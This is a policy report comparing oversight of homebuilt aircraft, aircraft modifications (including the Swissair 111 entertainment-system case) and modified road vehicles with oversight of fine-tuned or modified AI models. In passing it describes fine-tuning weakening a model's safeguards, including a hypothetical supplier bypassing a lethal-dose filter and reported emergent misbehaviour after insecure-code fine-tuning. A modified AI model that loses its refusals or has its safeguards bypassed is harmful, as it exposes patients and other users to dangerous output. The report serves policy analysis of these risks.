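Accidents also cluster at the start of a homebuilt aircraft's life. Among aircraft with known flight hours that had accidents from 2001 to 2010, 9 per cent of the homebuilts had flown for less than ten hours, compared with 0.3 per cent of the others. The main text of the study counts 34 accidents during Phase I in 2011, eight of them fatal, although its summary gives 32. Ten accidents that year happened on a new aircraft's first flight, including two in unregistered aircraft.

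The aircraft's faults are hard to separate from the pilot's inexperience with it. Homebuilt pilots who had accidents from 2001 to 2010 had a median flying time of 1,000 hours, compared with 810 for pilots in the factory-built group. But their median time in the type of aircraft they crashed was only 61 hours, compared with 152. For the Phase I pilots of 2011, that median was four hours.

The homebuilt category itself causes some of this unfamiliarity, so a statistical comparison should not remove all of it as a confounder. Many homebuilts handle unlike anything else the pilot has flown, and few are available to train on. The ban on carriage for hire protects paying passengers, but it adds to this shortage and so makes it harder for pilots to learn to fly homebuilts safely. An instructor who owns one needs special permission to charge for its use, and the NTSB found that the FAA's guidance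 on this permission was poor and varied between regions.

### The second owner

Of the 227 homebuilts in the 2011 accidents, 125 (55 per cent) belonged to people who had bought them used, but only about 24 per cent of respondents to the EAA's survey owned a used one. This suggests that later owners have more accidents than builders, though the survey was voluntary and builders may have been more willing to answer it. The NTSB said it could not determine whether later owners faced a higher risk.

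In 2011, 14 accidents happened on a new owner's first flight in a used homebuilt aircraft, compared with ten on the first flight of a newly built one. Five of the 14 were fatal and killed six people. Without knowing how many used aircraft changed hands that year, we can't say which kind of first flight is riskier. Still, the number is striking because most of these aircraft had already completed Phase I.

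One of the 14 was a Lancair 235 that took off from Heath, Ohio, in August 2011. The aircraft had flown 1,131 hours since 1990, but the pilot, who had bought it from the original builder almost a year earlier, had reportedly never flown it before. A witness saw it roll from side to side just above the runway, climb erratically, and dive into trees. The pilot died in the crash.

A factory-built aircraft comes with a handbook giving its speeds, limits and emergency procedures, but a homebuilt has one only if the builder wrote it, and the NTSB found that not all builders do. When an amphibious Aventura II crashed after take-off in Florida in March 2011, an FAA inspector found no checklist on board, no speeds posted in the cockpit and no coloured markings on the airspeed indicator. A builder may know this information by heart without writing it down, in which case a later buyer does not get it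 with the aircraft.

The rules did little to correct this. Two of the aircraft that crashed during Phase I had changed owners before testing was complete. The new owners became responsible for finishing the tests, and they told investigators that they had been flying to get to know the aircraft. No one had applied for a new certificate in either case.

An aircraft's design can also be hard to trace. A builder may register an aircraft under any manufacturer and model name, so a Van's RV-9 kit can appear in the FAA's database as a "John Doe Model 1". If the kit turns out to have a dangerous fault, the database will not show that this owner needs a warning.

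The NTSB asked the FAA to review each aircraft's test results and flight manual before Phase II, and to check its operating limits and supporting documents again whenever it changed owners. These proposals are mostly meant to preserve what the builder learned. They would keep the 51 per cent rule unchanged, and the design would still need no approval.

### Two Australian schemes

Australia has had both inspected and experimental homebuilts, which may allow a comparison between them. Under the older scheme, called amateur-built aircraft acceptance, the authorities inspected and accepted each aircraft. In 1998 the government added an experimental certificate modelled on the American one. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Amateur-built aircraft* (2013) examined 212 accidents involving single-engine homebuilts from 1988 to 2010.

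On private flights, homebuilts had 49.3 accidents per 100,000 hours and factory-built aircraft had 14.5. For accidents that killed or seriously injured someone, the rates were 12.7 and 2.2. The American and Australian rates are not directly comparable because the two countries define and count accidents differently, but homebuilts had higher rates than factory-built aircraft in both.

The Australian study does not show which scheme is safer, because the ATSB did not know how many hours each group flew and so could not calculate accident rates. From 1999 to 2010, accepted aircraft had 41 accidents and experimental aircraft had 46. Another 16 accidents involved aircraft that had moved from the old scheme to the new one, and the scheme was unknown for 18 more.

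Slightly less than half of the accidents to experimental aircraft happened in their first 40 hours, compared with about 30 per cent for accepted ones. The accepted aircraft were older and more often second-hand, so more of their flying came after those first hours, but the difference might also mean that earlier inspection catches faults. Accepted aircraft had relatively more total engine failures and landing-gear faults, while experimental aircraft had more partial losses of power. Loss of control made up a similar share of accidents in both groups.

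The accident rate for all homebuilts on private flights roughly halved, from 65 per 100,000 hours in the first half of the period to 33 in the second, when the experimental scheme was in use. The rate for factory-built aircraft fell less, from 17 to 12. The lighter rules evidently did not raise the overall homebuilt rate, but they may not have caused the fall either. A cluster of accidents from 1991 to 1993 raised the homebuilt rate for the first half, which would otherwise have been 48.

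The ATSB provides better evidence of the limits of test flying, which finds some faults but misses others that take longer to appear. It matched the homebuilt accidents with 548 accidents to factory-built aircraft of similar weight, speed and use. Even among homebuilts that had flown at least 40 hours, 46 per cent of accidents began with a mechanical fault, compared with 27 per cent in the matched group.

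This comparison also supports the American finding about pilots. Pilots who crashed homebuilt aircraft had about twice as much total experience as those who crashed factory-built ones (a median of 782 hours against 383), but about a third as much in the type they were flying (33.5 hours against 103.5). An earlier survey of homebuilt owners in general found a median of 200 hours in type.

### The record since 2011

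Fatal accidents in the United States fell from 54 in calendar year 2011 to 29 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, according to EAA (2026). The association puts the decline over the past decade at more than 25 per cent. It says its training and advice programmes grew over the same period, but this does not prove that they caused the decline.

A count does not show how dangerous each flight is, and the EAA gives no hourly rate. Dividing the 29 fatal accidents by the roughly 900,000 hours that homebuilts flew in 2010 gives a rough rate of 3.2 per 100,000 hours, compared with a rate of 5.27 in 2010. An EAA official says that flight hours in the experimental category have increased, so the true rate could be lower.

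Other flying has become safer too. The GAJSC's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026), the newsletter of a joint government and industry safety committee, estimates the rate for all general aviation at 0.52 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for fiscal 2026, as of late August. That figure includes both business jets and homebuilts, so it is not a fair benchmark for homebuilts. Homebuilts have probably become safer since 2010, but none of this is evidence that they have caught up with factory-built aircraft.

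### Who gets hurt

The accident figures only partly support the usual defence of the category, that builders risk mainly their own lives. In 2011 the 227 accident aircraft carried 300 people, of whom 67 died in 54 fatal accidents, so most of the fatal accidents must have killed one person, presumably the pilot. But many of the pilots had not built the aircraft they were flying, since more than half of the aircraft had been sold on. The main text of the NTSB study does not break down the deaths by builder, later owner and passenger.

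Phase I comes closer to the ideal. The builder was flying in 29 of the 34 accidents, and the pilot was alone in 32. One of the other two accidents killed both people on board.

Harm to people on the ground is harder to measure. The NTSB study's main text gives no count of such deaths or injuries. It describes a homebuilt that lost power on its first flight and hit a barn in Michigan, causing minor injuries to the pilot. In Australia, the ATSB found that most of the homebuilts that struck the ground did so in open country or among trees, and few did so in urban areas. One pilot died in 2000 when the engine failed after take-off and the aircraft came down on a sports field.

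According to the ATSB, the certification rules for homebuilts are designed to protect third parties, whereas factory-built aircraft must meet full design standards. Keeping test flights away from towns probably protects people on the ground, because it works even when the aircraft fails. The low number of urban crashes doesn't prove this, because small aircraft of every kind spend much of their time over open country, and neither study compares homebuilts that obeyed the limits with any that did not.

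### What carries over to AI models

The second-owner problem applies almost unchanged to modified AI models. Suppose the hospital supplier's staff have learned that their model confuses two drugs with similar names, so they check every letter that mentions either. If they sell the model to another company, the buyer gets the weights but may not be told about the confusion. The model may have worked well for years, as the Lancair had, because the people using it knew its faults.

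The problem is larger for AI because a model can have thousands of owners at once, while an aircraft has only one. Many of these owners will also modify the model, and some will publish their versions for others to change again. The NTSB's remedy would suit such models well. The modifier would have to pass on a record of the tests, known faults and limits of use, and the next recipient would have to check it before using the model. It would also help if a modified model's name identified the original. Aircraft registers have the same problem with entries like "John Doe Model 1", which don't identify the aircraft's design.

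The engine failures have a parallel in modified AI systems. A developer's tests of a model do not cover the database, prompts and software that a modifier puts around it, just as an engine's certificate does not cover home-made fuel lines. It makes sense to repeat the tests after a major change in both cases. This should be easier for a model, since a modifier can run thousands of trial questions without endangering a test pilot. Deciding which changes are major is difficult, however, because the size of a change is a poor predictor of its effect on safeguards.

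Amateur builders risk their own safety if they test poorly, but suppliers of modified AI models mostly do not. A builder who signs the logbook without finishing the tests will often be the next person to fly the aircraft. Even with this incentive to test properly, 16 per cent of the builders in the EAA's survey described their test plans as "somewhat informal", and the NTSB thought it likely that some never met the aims of Phase I. The supplier's engineers may lose a contract or face a lawsuit if the model fails, but they will not take the doses in the discharge letters, so their self-certification rests on a weaker incentive.

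The 51 per cent rule wouldn't make sense for AI either. It gives lighter treatment to people who do most of the work themselves. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of the training that went into the original model, so almost no modifier would qualify, and any who did would in effect be original developers. The recreation condition would transfer more easily, since a regulator could reserve an experimental tier for hobbyists and researchers. But that tier would exclude the hospital supplier and every other business that sells a modified model.

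## Changes to certified aircraft

An airline that wants to add equipment to a factory-built aircraft cannot use the experimental category open to amateur builders, because the aircraft must still carry paying passengers. The company that installs the equipment must instead show that the aircraft still meets the conditions of the manufacturer's approval. The hospital supplier is in a similar position, since its customers rely on another company's test results. American aviation rules classify changes by their effect on the aircraft and require more evidence for changes with larger effects.

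### From a minor change to a new design

*Changes to Type Certificates*, in the US government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR), classifies a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. All other changes are major. For minor changes, the FAA can accept an approval method that lets a company proceed before submitting any technical data.

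The meaning of "appreciable" is open to dispute. In 2009 the FAA drafted guidance on how to tell minor changes from major ones. MARPA (2009), a trade association for makers of modifications and replacement parts, objected that the guidance would force companies to classify every change formally. The regulation does not require this. According to AIN's *FAA Rewriting AC on Type Design Changes* (2010), the association also complained that the draft added to the uncertainty.

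An owner who wants to make a major alteration to a single aircraft can sometimes get a field approval, in which an FAA inspector examines the technical data for the alteration and approves it for that aircraft only. Inspectors no longer approve data this way for use on several aircraft.

A company that wants to sell the same major change to many owners needs a supplemental type certificate. The eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates* requires anyone who makes a major change to a design without holding its type certificate to apply for a supplemental one. The original manufacturer can either do the same or apply to amend its own certificate. A supplemental certificate consists of the FAA's approval of the change and the type certificate already issued, so it has no force apart from the original approval. Others may make the alteration only with the holder's written permission.

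Some changes are so extensive that the modifier must apply for a new type certificate, as if it had designed the aircraft itself. Section 21.19 of the regulations, reprinted in CustomsMobile's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, requires this when a change in design, power, thrust or weight means the FAA would have to investigate nearly everything about the aircraft again.

For most aircraft, any voluntary change that may make them louder counts as an "acoustical change" and must meet the noise rules, whether it is otherwise minor or major. Similar provisions cover exhaust emissions and fuel efficiency.

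### Old standards or new ones

Aircraft stay in service for decades while safety standards tighten. If modifiers had to meet only the standards of the original certificate, they could keep changing old designs without ever meeting current ones. But few owners would pay for improvements if each one required bringing the whole aircraft up to date.

Under the changed-product rule, section 21.101, a change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force on the date of the application. The modifier can use older standards for areas that the change does not affect, or where the newer ones would be impractical or add little to safety. The modifier can also use older standards if the FAA finds that the change is not "significant".

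A change is always significant if it abandons the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if it invalidates the assumptions behind its certification. The FAA must also consider each change together with earlier relevant ones, which makes it harder to split a large redesign into steps that each look harmless. Most aeroplanes of 6,000 pounds or less can keep their original standards unless the FAA decides otherwise for a particular area. If a feature is so new that no adequate standard exists, the FAA writes special conditions for it.

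The first version of the rule, published in 2000, required the applicant to show that the "changed product" complied. The FAA later limited this requirement to the change and the areas it affects. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* states that this was the original intent. The rule therefore depends on someone being able to determine where the effects of a change end.

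### What the modifier must show

An applicant for a major change must supply the technical data, show how the change and the areas it affects comply, and sign a statement that they do. After approval, section 21.50 of the regulations requires the holder of a supplemental certificate to give owners maintenance instructions, and section 21.3 requires the holder to report failures that have led to certain dangerous events, such as fires.

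The modifier often has to do all this without the manufacturer's design data. The rules on supplemental certificates do not require the manufacturer to share its drawings or calculations. A modifier can try to buy them, work from the manuals and wiring diagrams the airline holds, or measure and test an aircraft. The FAA's *Guide for Obtaining a Supplemental Type Certificate* (2007) describes one method of showing compliance but lets applicants use another if the FAA accepts it.

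Anyone with the right scales can weigh an aircraft, and a test flight will show whether new equipment interferes with the radios. It is harder to tell from a finished aircraft why its designers connected one system to a particular power supply and kept another system off it.

### Swissair's entertainment system

In 1996 Swissair hired Interactive Flight Technologies, a company with a background in gaming machines, to put a system for films, shopping and gaming into its MD-11 airliners. The company subcontracted the design and installation to Hollingsead International. Hollingsead hired Santa Barbara Aerospace, which the FAA had authorised to issue supplemental certificates on its behalf. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *In-flight entertainment network (IFEN)* describes what went wrong.

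The contract between Interactive Flight Technologies and Hollingsead left the airline to define how the system would connect to the aircraft's power. Swissair's specification did not cover this, and the board found no record that either company had specifically asked about it. Hollingsead's staff reportedly had no specific knowledge of the MD-11's electrical system. The manufacturer's wiring diagrams first appear in a version of Hollingsead's electrical calculations approved in October 1997, nine months after the first working installation was certified.

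Missing data only partly explains the mistake. Hollingsead first planned to draw power from the "cabin buses", the circuits that supply non-essential equipment in the passenger cabin. It noted in an early draft of its calculations that these circuits lose power in an emergency. When Hollingsead found that the cabin buses could not supply all 257 planned seats, it moved four of the six power units to another circuit without considering the effect on emergency procedures.

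The MD-11's checklist for smoke of unknown origin began with a switch marked CABIN BUS, which was meant to cut power to everything non-essential in the cabin. The added entertainment system stayed on when pilots used the switch. They could shut it down only by pulling circuit breakers, and the board thought they were probably unaware that it would still have power. Swissair had asked for a master switch in the cabin, but nobody installed one. Interactive Flight Technologies, which would have lost money whenever the system was unavailable, preferred to control it through software.

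Several checks failed to catch this. In an August 1996 letter, Santa Barbara Aerospace told the FAA that the system was "non-essential, non-required" and would not significantly increase the pilots' workload. It never amended the letter when the power supply changed. The FAA's reviewers added a fire test and an impact test that used a bowling ball to simulate a passenger's head striking the food tray, but they did not notice that one passage described a telephone installation instead of an entertainment system. The Swiss authority accepted the American certificate without formally validating it.

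The "non-essential" label also reduced the analysis required. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Air transportation safety investigation report A98H0003*, the safety assessment concentrated on what would happen if the new system failed. Since a failure would have only minor consequences, the analysis could stop there. But the danger arose in normal operation, when the system kept drawing power after the crew had tried to turn it off. The installers' tests for failures and radio interference would not have revealed this.

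Santa Barbara Aerospace issued the certificate in November 1996 for wiring and mounts in one aircraft, before anyone had finished the electrical calculations. Five amendments followed, and one extended the certificate to Swissair's whole MD-11 fleet. The maintenance instructions came out two months after the first approval of a working system, and Santa Barbara Aerospace did not send them to the FAA group that was supposed to review them. Swissair later reduced the system to 61 seats in first and business class, but Hollingsead did not update the calculations for the aircraft that crashed.

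### The cause of the fire

On 2 September 1998, Swissair Flight 111 left New York for Geneva. About 53 minutes into the flight, the pilots smelled something odd and then saw a little smoke, which they thought was coming from the air conditioning. They turned towards Halifax, unaware that a fire was spreading above the ceiling. Less than 21 minutes after the first smell, the aircraft hit the sea near Peggy's Cove, Nova Scotia, killing all 229 people on board.

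The board concluded that the fire most likely began when an electrical arc from damaged wiring above the right rear of the cockpit ignited the flammable cover of an insulation blanket. A power cable from the entertainment system, which investigators determined had been in that area, had an arc mark that fire damage was unlikely to explain. The investigators thought this arc was probably associated with the start of the fire, but they could not conclude that it was the first arc. At least one other wire was probably involved, and it could have belonged to either the entertainment system or the aircraft. The investigators could not determine what had damaged the cable's insulation.

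The Transportation Safety Board of Canada called the mistaken power connection a "latent unsafe condition" but found no link between it and the start or spread of the fire. The crew switched off the cabin buses about 13 minutes after the first smell, when the fire was already well under way. The executive summary of the board's *Swissair 111 Investigation Report* lists weak standards for supplemental certificates among the risks that the board could not show had played a direct role.

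The board listed inadequate flammability standards for aircraft materials first among the causes. Even if the arc did begin on the entertainment cable, it threatened the aircraft only because nearby material, which the certification standards had allowed, caught fire so easily.

The crash is therefore weak evidence that badly reviewed modifications kill people, but the investigation is good evidence that reviewers can miss one that is incompatible with the aircraft. A later FAA survey, whose results do not depend on what started the fire, found comparable flaws in about 10 per cent of similar entertainment-system certificates. In those cases, the crew could not cut the system's power without interfering with essential systems.

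Swissair removed the system, and the design lost its certification. The board then recommended that regulators require a quantitative analysis of how every system added under a supplemental certificate fits the aircraft's approved procedures. Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, disagreed that every system needed one. In 2006 it issued guidance that entertainment systems should draw power from circuits that supply nothing needed for safe flight, and that there must be a way to turn them off. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *TSB Recommendation A03-04* records that the board closed the matter in 2020 as "Satisfactory in Part", accepting that some risk could remain.

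### How far the comparison with AI goes

Williams and colleagues use supplemental certificates as a template for AI regulation. They stress that the certificate covers a new part's effect on the whole aircraft, and suggest that an evaluation of a modified model could likewise check that it is still safe to use. Minor updates might need little or no oversight, while major ones would require a full re-evaluation.

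The comparison works best for changes around a model that don't alter its weights. If the hospital supplier connects an unmodified model to a patient database, an engineer can list which records the model can now read and check what happens when the connection fails. The Swissair mistake could also easily happen here. Suppose the original developer provides a filter that blocks advice on lethal doses, but the supplier's software collects each letter before it reaches the filter. The letters might pass every test of style and accuracy even though the supplier had unknowingly bypassed a safeguard.

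Fine-tuning is much harder to fit into the aviation rules. The changed-product rule can exempt areas that a change does not affect because an engineer can be confident, for example, that a new galley will not alter the shape of the wing. But in the insecure-code experiments, fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's answers to questions unrelated to programming, so someone who fine-tunes a model cannot assume that its behaviour on any subject has stayed the same.

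The test for a minor change is also harder to apply to a fine-tuned model. An aircraft engineer can often estimate the effect of a change from drawings and calculations before making it, but the hospital supplier would have to fine-tune its model and test it to find out.

However, models are inexpensive to retest. If the original developer shared its safety tests, the supplier could run them all on the fine-tuned version without first deciding which areas the change had affected. This would not catch every problem, because the tests may not cover the supplier's use. Swissair's installers also ran tests, but no test involved going through the smoke checklist with the entertainment system on.

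The noise rule may therefore be a better guide for fine-tuning than the division into minor and major changes. A regulator could require a new test of safeguards after any change that might weaken them, however small. Since even harmless training data can weaken safeguards, this requirement would apply to nearly all fine-tuning, and it would be tolerable only if the test were quick and largely automatic. The regulator could also reduce the burden by agreeing on certain changes with developers in advance, as American medical-device rules allow for manufacturers' software changes.

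Asking whether the original assumptions still hold also works well for AI models. A developer may have tested its model assuming that its own filters would be running, or that nobody would use the model to write medical records. Williams and colleagues list a similar criterion for deciding which modifiers to regulate: whether the conditions behind the developer's safety case (its structured argument that the model is safe) still apply. But a modifier can check this only if the developer has written those conditions down and shared them.

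Better information sharing would help AI modifiers, but probably less than it would have helped Hollingsead. The MD-11's existing wiring diagrams could have shown which circuits the emergency switch controlled. An AI developer can share its test results, known weaknesses and a description of its safety training, but it has no equivalent diagram of the weights that would let the hospital supplier work out whether training on discharge letters will weaken the model's refusals.

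## Modified and one-off road vehicles

A company with a supplemental type certificate can spread the cost of engineering analysis by selling the same change to many airlines. Someone who fits an electric motor to one old car can't do that, and can't crash-test the car without destroying it. Road-vehicle authorities have therefore had to find cheaper ways to assess single vehicles. Britain and New Zealand have both done so, but they differ on which changes need an inspection and who should carry it out.

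### Britain's test for a single car

Type approval suits a manufacturer that can destroy a few cars in tests and then build thousands to the same design. Individual Vehicle Approval (IVA) is the British route for anyone who makes or imports one vehicle or a very small number. An examiner from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) inspects the finished car, and the certificate covers only that car.

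The government's guidance, *Individual vehicle approval*, describes two levels of inspection. The basic one is a visual check and some other tests, and the applicant normally needs no documentary evidence. It is open to kit cars, rebuilt cars, personal imports, hearses and a few other groups. All other vehicles need the normal inspection, which is more detailed, applies extra standards and requires documents to show that the vehicle meets them. An owner whose vehicle fails has 14 days to appeal to an independent inspector and must not alter the vehicle in the meantime.

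Owners can also pay to use a model report, which an authorised laboratory produces by testing a "master vehicle" of exactly the same specification. This arrangement would work even better for AI models, because a computer can confirm in seconds that two model files are identical. If the hospital supplier had chosen a derivative model that somebody else had already tested, it could have paid for those results instead of repeating the tests.

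The scheme's main weakness is that its rules depend on when a vehicle is modified. According to DVSA's *IVA 1C Guidance Notes* (2025), a car needs fresh approval if someone modifies it before its first registration in a way that invalidates the original approval. But the approval regulations do not apply once the car is registered. A converter may therefore need an inspection for altering a new van the day before registration, but not for doing the same work the day after. Exceptions include hydrogen and natural-gas fuel systems, which need a special order if an owner adds them after registration. A similar rule for AI would miss almost everyone who modifies a model, because outsiders usually start work on it after its release.

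### When a car lost its identity

Until August 2025, one group of registered cars did have to go through IVA. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA), which keeps the national register, could decide that an owner had "radically altered" a car so much that it was no longer the same vehicle. It used a points system, which the import company ShipMyCar sets out in ShipMyCar's *Radically Altered Vehicles & DVLA Inspections*:

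| Original part still on the car | Points |
|---|---|
| Chassis or one-piece bodyshell, unmodified (or new from the manufacturer) | 5 |
| Suspension, front and back | 2 |
| Both axles | 2 |
| Transmission | 2 |
| Steering assembly | 2 |
| Engine | 1 |

A car needed eight of the 14 points, including five from the chassis or bodyshell. A car that fell short had to pass a basic IVA inspection and would probably receive a "Q" number plate, which IBTimes UK's *DVLA Car Registration Updates* describes as a sign that a vehicle's history cannot be verified.

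The points measured how much of the original car survived, not whether the changes were safe. An owner could replace the steering, the suspension and both axles and still keep eight points, as long as the bodyshell, transmission and engine were original. An owner who cut and welded the chassis would fail, however skilled the work. The EU's compute threshold for modified AI models has a similar weakness.

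The government asked for views on the policy between May and July 2024. AM Online's *DVLA findings highlight mixed views on classic car EV conversions* reports that some respondents said the rules made it too hard for a car converted to electric power to keep its identity. The DVLA received more than 1,350 responses and replaced the policy on 26 August 2025 (DVLA, 2025). Owners no longer have to report like-for-like repairs that leave the car's appearance and registration details unchanged. They must report structural modifications, but the car usually keeps its identification number and registration.

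DVLA's *Modified vehicle statement (V627/3)* (2025) lists cutting into the chassis or bodyshell and changing the car's dimensions as examples of structural modifications. The owner sends DVLA this form with photographs, the log book and evidence of a current MOT (the annual roadworthiness test). According to the government's guidance on *Structurally modified vehicles*, DVLA then issues a new log book stating that the car differs from the manufacturer's specification.

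The new policy relies heavily on owners. DVLA's *Making changes to a vehicle* tells them to classify their own changes as accurately as possible. But DVSA's *Apply for Individual Vehicle Approval (IVA)* still lists "radically altered" cars among those that need individual approval, so the boundary between a reportable change and one that requires a test remains unclear.

### An electric conversion under both policies

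Suppose the owner of a 1975 saloon with a one-piece steel bodyshell replaces the engine and gearbox with an electric motor and puts the batteries in the boot without cutting any metal. Under the old policy, the car would have lost three points and kept 11, enough to keep its identity without an IVA inspection, even though it now carried a high-voltage battery that its designers had never considered.

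The second owner keeps the original gearbox but cuts a hole in the floor for the batteries. The suspension, axles, transmission and steering still earn eight points, but the car fails because none of those points come from the bodyshell. DVLA could then demand a basic inspection and a Q plate.

Under the new policy, both owners normally keep their number plates. HCVA's *Structurally Modified Vehicles*, a guide from a classic-vehicle association, lists electric conversions as structural modifications, so both owners must report the work. Cars of this age can usually skip the annual MOT, but these two owners must prove that theirs have had one since the conversion.

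The new policy treats the two cars more consistently and records both on the register. However, the second car no longer has to pass an approval inspection, and an MOT is a poor substitute because it checks a car's condition, not the design of a conversion. DVLA's announcement included no crash figures for either policy, so it is hard to say whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Future buyers can now see from the log book that someone has altered the car, but they learn much less about how well the work was done.

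### New Zealand's hobbyist rule-writers

New Zealand requires a certificate for many changes to cars already on the road. The rules come from the Low Volume Vehicle Technical Association (LVVTA), a society of motoring clubs that works under contract to the New Zealand Transport Agency (NZTA). A "low volume vehicle" is one modified or built from scratch, individually or in small numbers.

The arrangement began as a protest against draft government standards. In the 1980s, a New Zealander could register a home-made car at the post office. The new standards would have required anyone who altered a regulated part to repeat the manufacturer's tests. LVVTA's *What Do We Do?* explains that a large manufacturer can recover that cost from thousands of sales, but a home builder would have had to give up the hobby. The New Zealand Hot Rod Association persuaded officials to let it write its own rules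 and appoint its own inspectors, and it certified its first cars in April 1992. Other clubs set up parallel schemes, but the quality of inspections varied between them, so LVVTA merged the schemes into one in 1996.

Owners can make minor changes without a certificate, and a published schedule sets the threshold above which each kind of modification needs one. NZTA says suspension, engine, seat and steering modifications are the most likely to need a certificate. Some exemptions are very narrow. One covers a single brand of child seat, if the seat meets a particular Australian standard and a named Auckland firm or its agents installed it before June 2012. Rules this detailed take years to write, but they let regulators treat a small change to the steering more strictly than a large change to something harmless.

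LVVTA's *LVV ORS Chapter 1* (2025) describes how the system works when an owner goes over the threshold:

1. An inspector notices the modification during the car's regular "warrant of fitness" inspection and looks for a plate that lists it.
2. If the plate is missing or incomplete, the inspector withholds the warrant and sends the owner to a low volume vehicle certifier.
3. The certifier examines the car against LVVTA's standards, orders any repairs, fits a plate and sends LVVTA the forms and photographs.
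4. LVVTA reviews the file and activates the plate. The owner then returns to the first inspector for the warrant.

Since February 2021 the plate has been an electronic tag. Anyone with a suitable phone can scan it to see a list and photographs of the approved changes. This addresses the second-owner problem better than the British log book does, and it leaves a buyer much better informed than the buyer of a homebuilt aircraft whose builder never wrote a manual. A modified AI model could carry a similar record, but the record would be easier to lose, because anyone can copy a model file without its documentation, while removing a plate means unscrewing it or cutting it off.

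Certifiers issue between 6,000 and 6,500 certificates a year and have approved more than 200,000 vehicles since 1992. No formal qualification in vehicle modification exists. LVVTA argues that neither a mechanic's training nor an engineering degree is enough, and that good certifiers learn from a lifetime of building cars. If the standards do not cover a design, the owner can apply to LVVTA's Technical Advisory Committee, which may ask for tests or calculations before work begins.

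The government keeps control of the certifiers. According to LVVTA's *LVV ORS Chapter 16* (2025), NZTA appoints and disciplines certifiers, approves LVVTA's main documents and audits it every year. LVVTA writes the rules, trains the certifiers, checks their files and issues the plates.

This gives a lobby group considerable power over its own members. LVVTA's mission includes promoting New Zealanders' right to use modified vehicles, and most of its income comes from a levy on each certificate, so it has reasons to keep the rules lenient and the number of approvals high. LVVTA answers that enthusiasts have the most to lose from a scandal, because the government could take away their freedom to modify cars. That argument is plausible for people who drive what they build, but it would be weaker for an association of AI companies, whose members sell their modified models to hospitals and other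 customers.

### Eight vehicles in Auckland

In 2013 LVVTA discovered that a certifier in the Auckland region had wrongly approved eight unsafe modified vehicles. According to LVVTA (2014), they got through because its staff checked that every application was complete but examined the technical content of only a sample, concentrating on certifiers with poor records, and this certifier had always had a good record. Four of the vehicles received plates before a random review of the fifth revealed problems, and staff then withheld the remaining plates.

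The vehicles in that document, which LVVTA did not identify, appear to be Skoda Yetis that a company called U-Drive Mobility had converted so that people could drive them from a wheelchair. Scoop's *LVVTA March 2015 UDM rebuttal* (2015) reproduces LVVTA's account of the case and the company's objections. The company had cut out the steel floor and glued in an aluminium sandwich panel. According to LVVTA, nobody had tested the structure before the association intervened. In the first test, in July 2013, the panel around the front seat-belt mountings collapsed at about half the required load. LVVTA eventually listed almost 400 faults and unanswered questions across the eight cars, and NZTA revoked their certification on 20 December 2013.

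The company accepted that the mounting had failed, but said it was strong enough for one belt and failed only because it had to hold two. It redesigned the mounting and disputed nearly everything else. In *U Drive Mobility wheelchair car shutdown* (Scoop, 2015), the company says that experts hired by NZTA found the floor, glue and suspension sound, and that the owners got their cars back on the road after 12 months under an exemption. This is the company's summary of the experts' findings. "Unsafe" is LVVTA's judgement, and the seat-belt test is the best-supported part of it.

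The approvals were faulty even if the cars were sound. LVVTA required certifiers to consult it about complex modifications that a company planned to repeat, and it says the certifier of these cars chose not to. The company believes he did ask for help and got none. It also says he had helped to design the car, which would mean he was partly judging his own work.

The case also showed a limit of the hobbyists' expertise. LVVTA based its standards largely on what had worked in the past, which was little help with a glued aluminium floor. It had five staff and no specialist in such materials, so it brought in more than 20 outside experts, whose qualifications the company then attacked. AI regulators could easily face the same problem, because people who know the established ways of modifying a model may have no experience with a new method.

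LVVTA changed its procedures in 2014. Certifiers must now declare whether a vehicle is a one-off or part of a series, and series vehicles get priority for technical review. Some changes, such as lowered floors and stretched limousines, always get a technical review, however good the certifier's record. The software that produces the plates displays a warning when staff type the name of such a change. Certifiers must contact LVVTA before any work starts, except for very low-risk series work (LVVTA, 2014). LVVTA also removed four certifiers with persistently poor records from its group insurance scheme.

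These reforms moved attention from the person who approves a change to the change itself. This makes sense because a reliable certifier can still misjudge an unfamiliar design. The focus on series also makes sense because every copy repeats a mistake in the design. Almost any commercial AI model would count as series production, including the hospital supplier's once it had a second customer.

LVVTA decided not to review every file in full. It received up to 40 applications a day and estimated that full review would take more than one extra full-time employee, which it did not consider a good use of money. That saving seems questionable, because the association says it spent more than 750 hours on the Skodas, or over four months of one person's time. But LVVTA also warned that even a full review would miss some errors, and the Skodas were the first such failure it knew of in more than 131,000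 certifications.

### Who checks the inspectors

New Zealand's system depends on NZTA noticing when inspectors do poor work, and for years it often failed to act. In 2018 a passenger died when a seat belt failed in a car that had recently received a warrant of fitness. According to the Office of the Auditor-General's *Regulating vehicle safety inspections* (2025), investigators found that the inspector and the garage had a history of breaking the rules, and that NZTA had done little each time and had not considered the overall pattern. They also found 850 other cases in which NZTA had not acted on known problems, 152 of them high priority. Reviewers concluded that the agency had treated the people it regulated like customers.

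After an investigation, NZTA suspended a garage near the scene of a fatal crash that January, the Northern Advocate reported. The agency offered free rechecks to the owners of 1,956 vehicles that the garage had passed in the previous year. Of the 741 vehicles rechecked, 63 per cent failed. Owners who already suspected a fault may have been more likely to return, so the failure rate for all 1,956 could be lower.

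These findings concern the inspectors who issue ordinary warrants. The Auditor-General did not examine low volume vehicle certifiers. Warrant inspections are supposed to catch uncertified modifications, so if the inspector barely looks at the car, the owner may never hear that it needs a certificate.

Specialist certifiers have failed too. NZTA suspended an Auckland certifier of heavy-vehicle towing connections in October 2018, according to the agency's *Heavy vehicle certification information for customers*, and later revoked his certifications in bulk. For up to 1,700 of these, according to a notice on Scoop, owners received an exemption or could apply for one, allowing them to keep towing for three, six or 12 months. A regulator that relies on a few approved testers of AI models should expect to face a similar choice between withdrawing many products at once and leaving doubtful ones in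 use when a tester proves unreliable.

The Auditor-General found that NZTA had since become much more likely to spot bad inspections and act on them. It now visits warrant inspectors at least every three years and reviews low volume certifiers on the same minimum schedule, with more visits for those who score badly. In 2023/24 it completed over 5,200 reviews of inspectors and garages, against a target of 3,500. But *Part 4* of the Auditor-General's report, on future inspections, points out that NZTA measures how much reviewing it does, not whether the reviews make vehicles safer.

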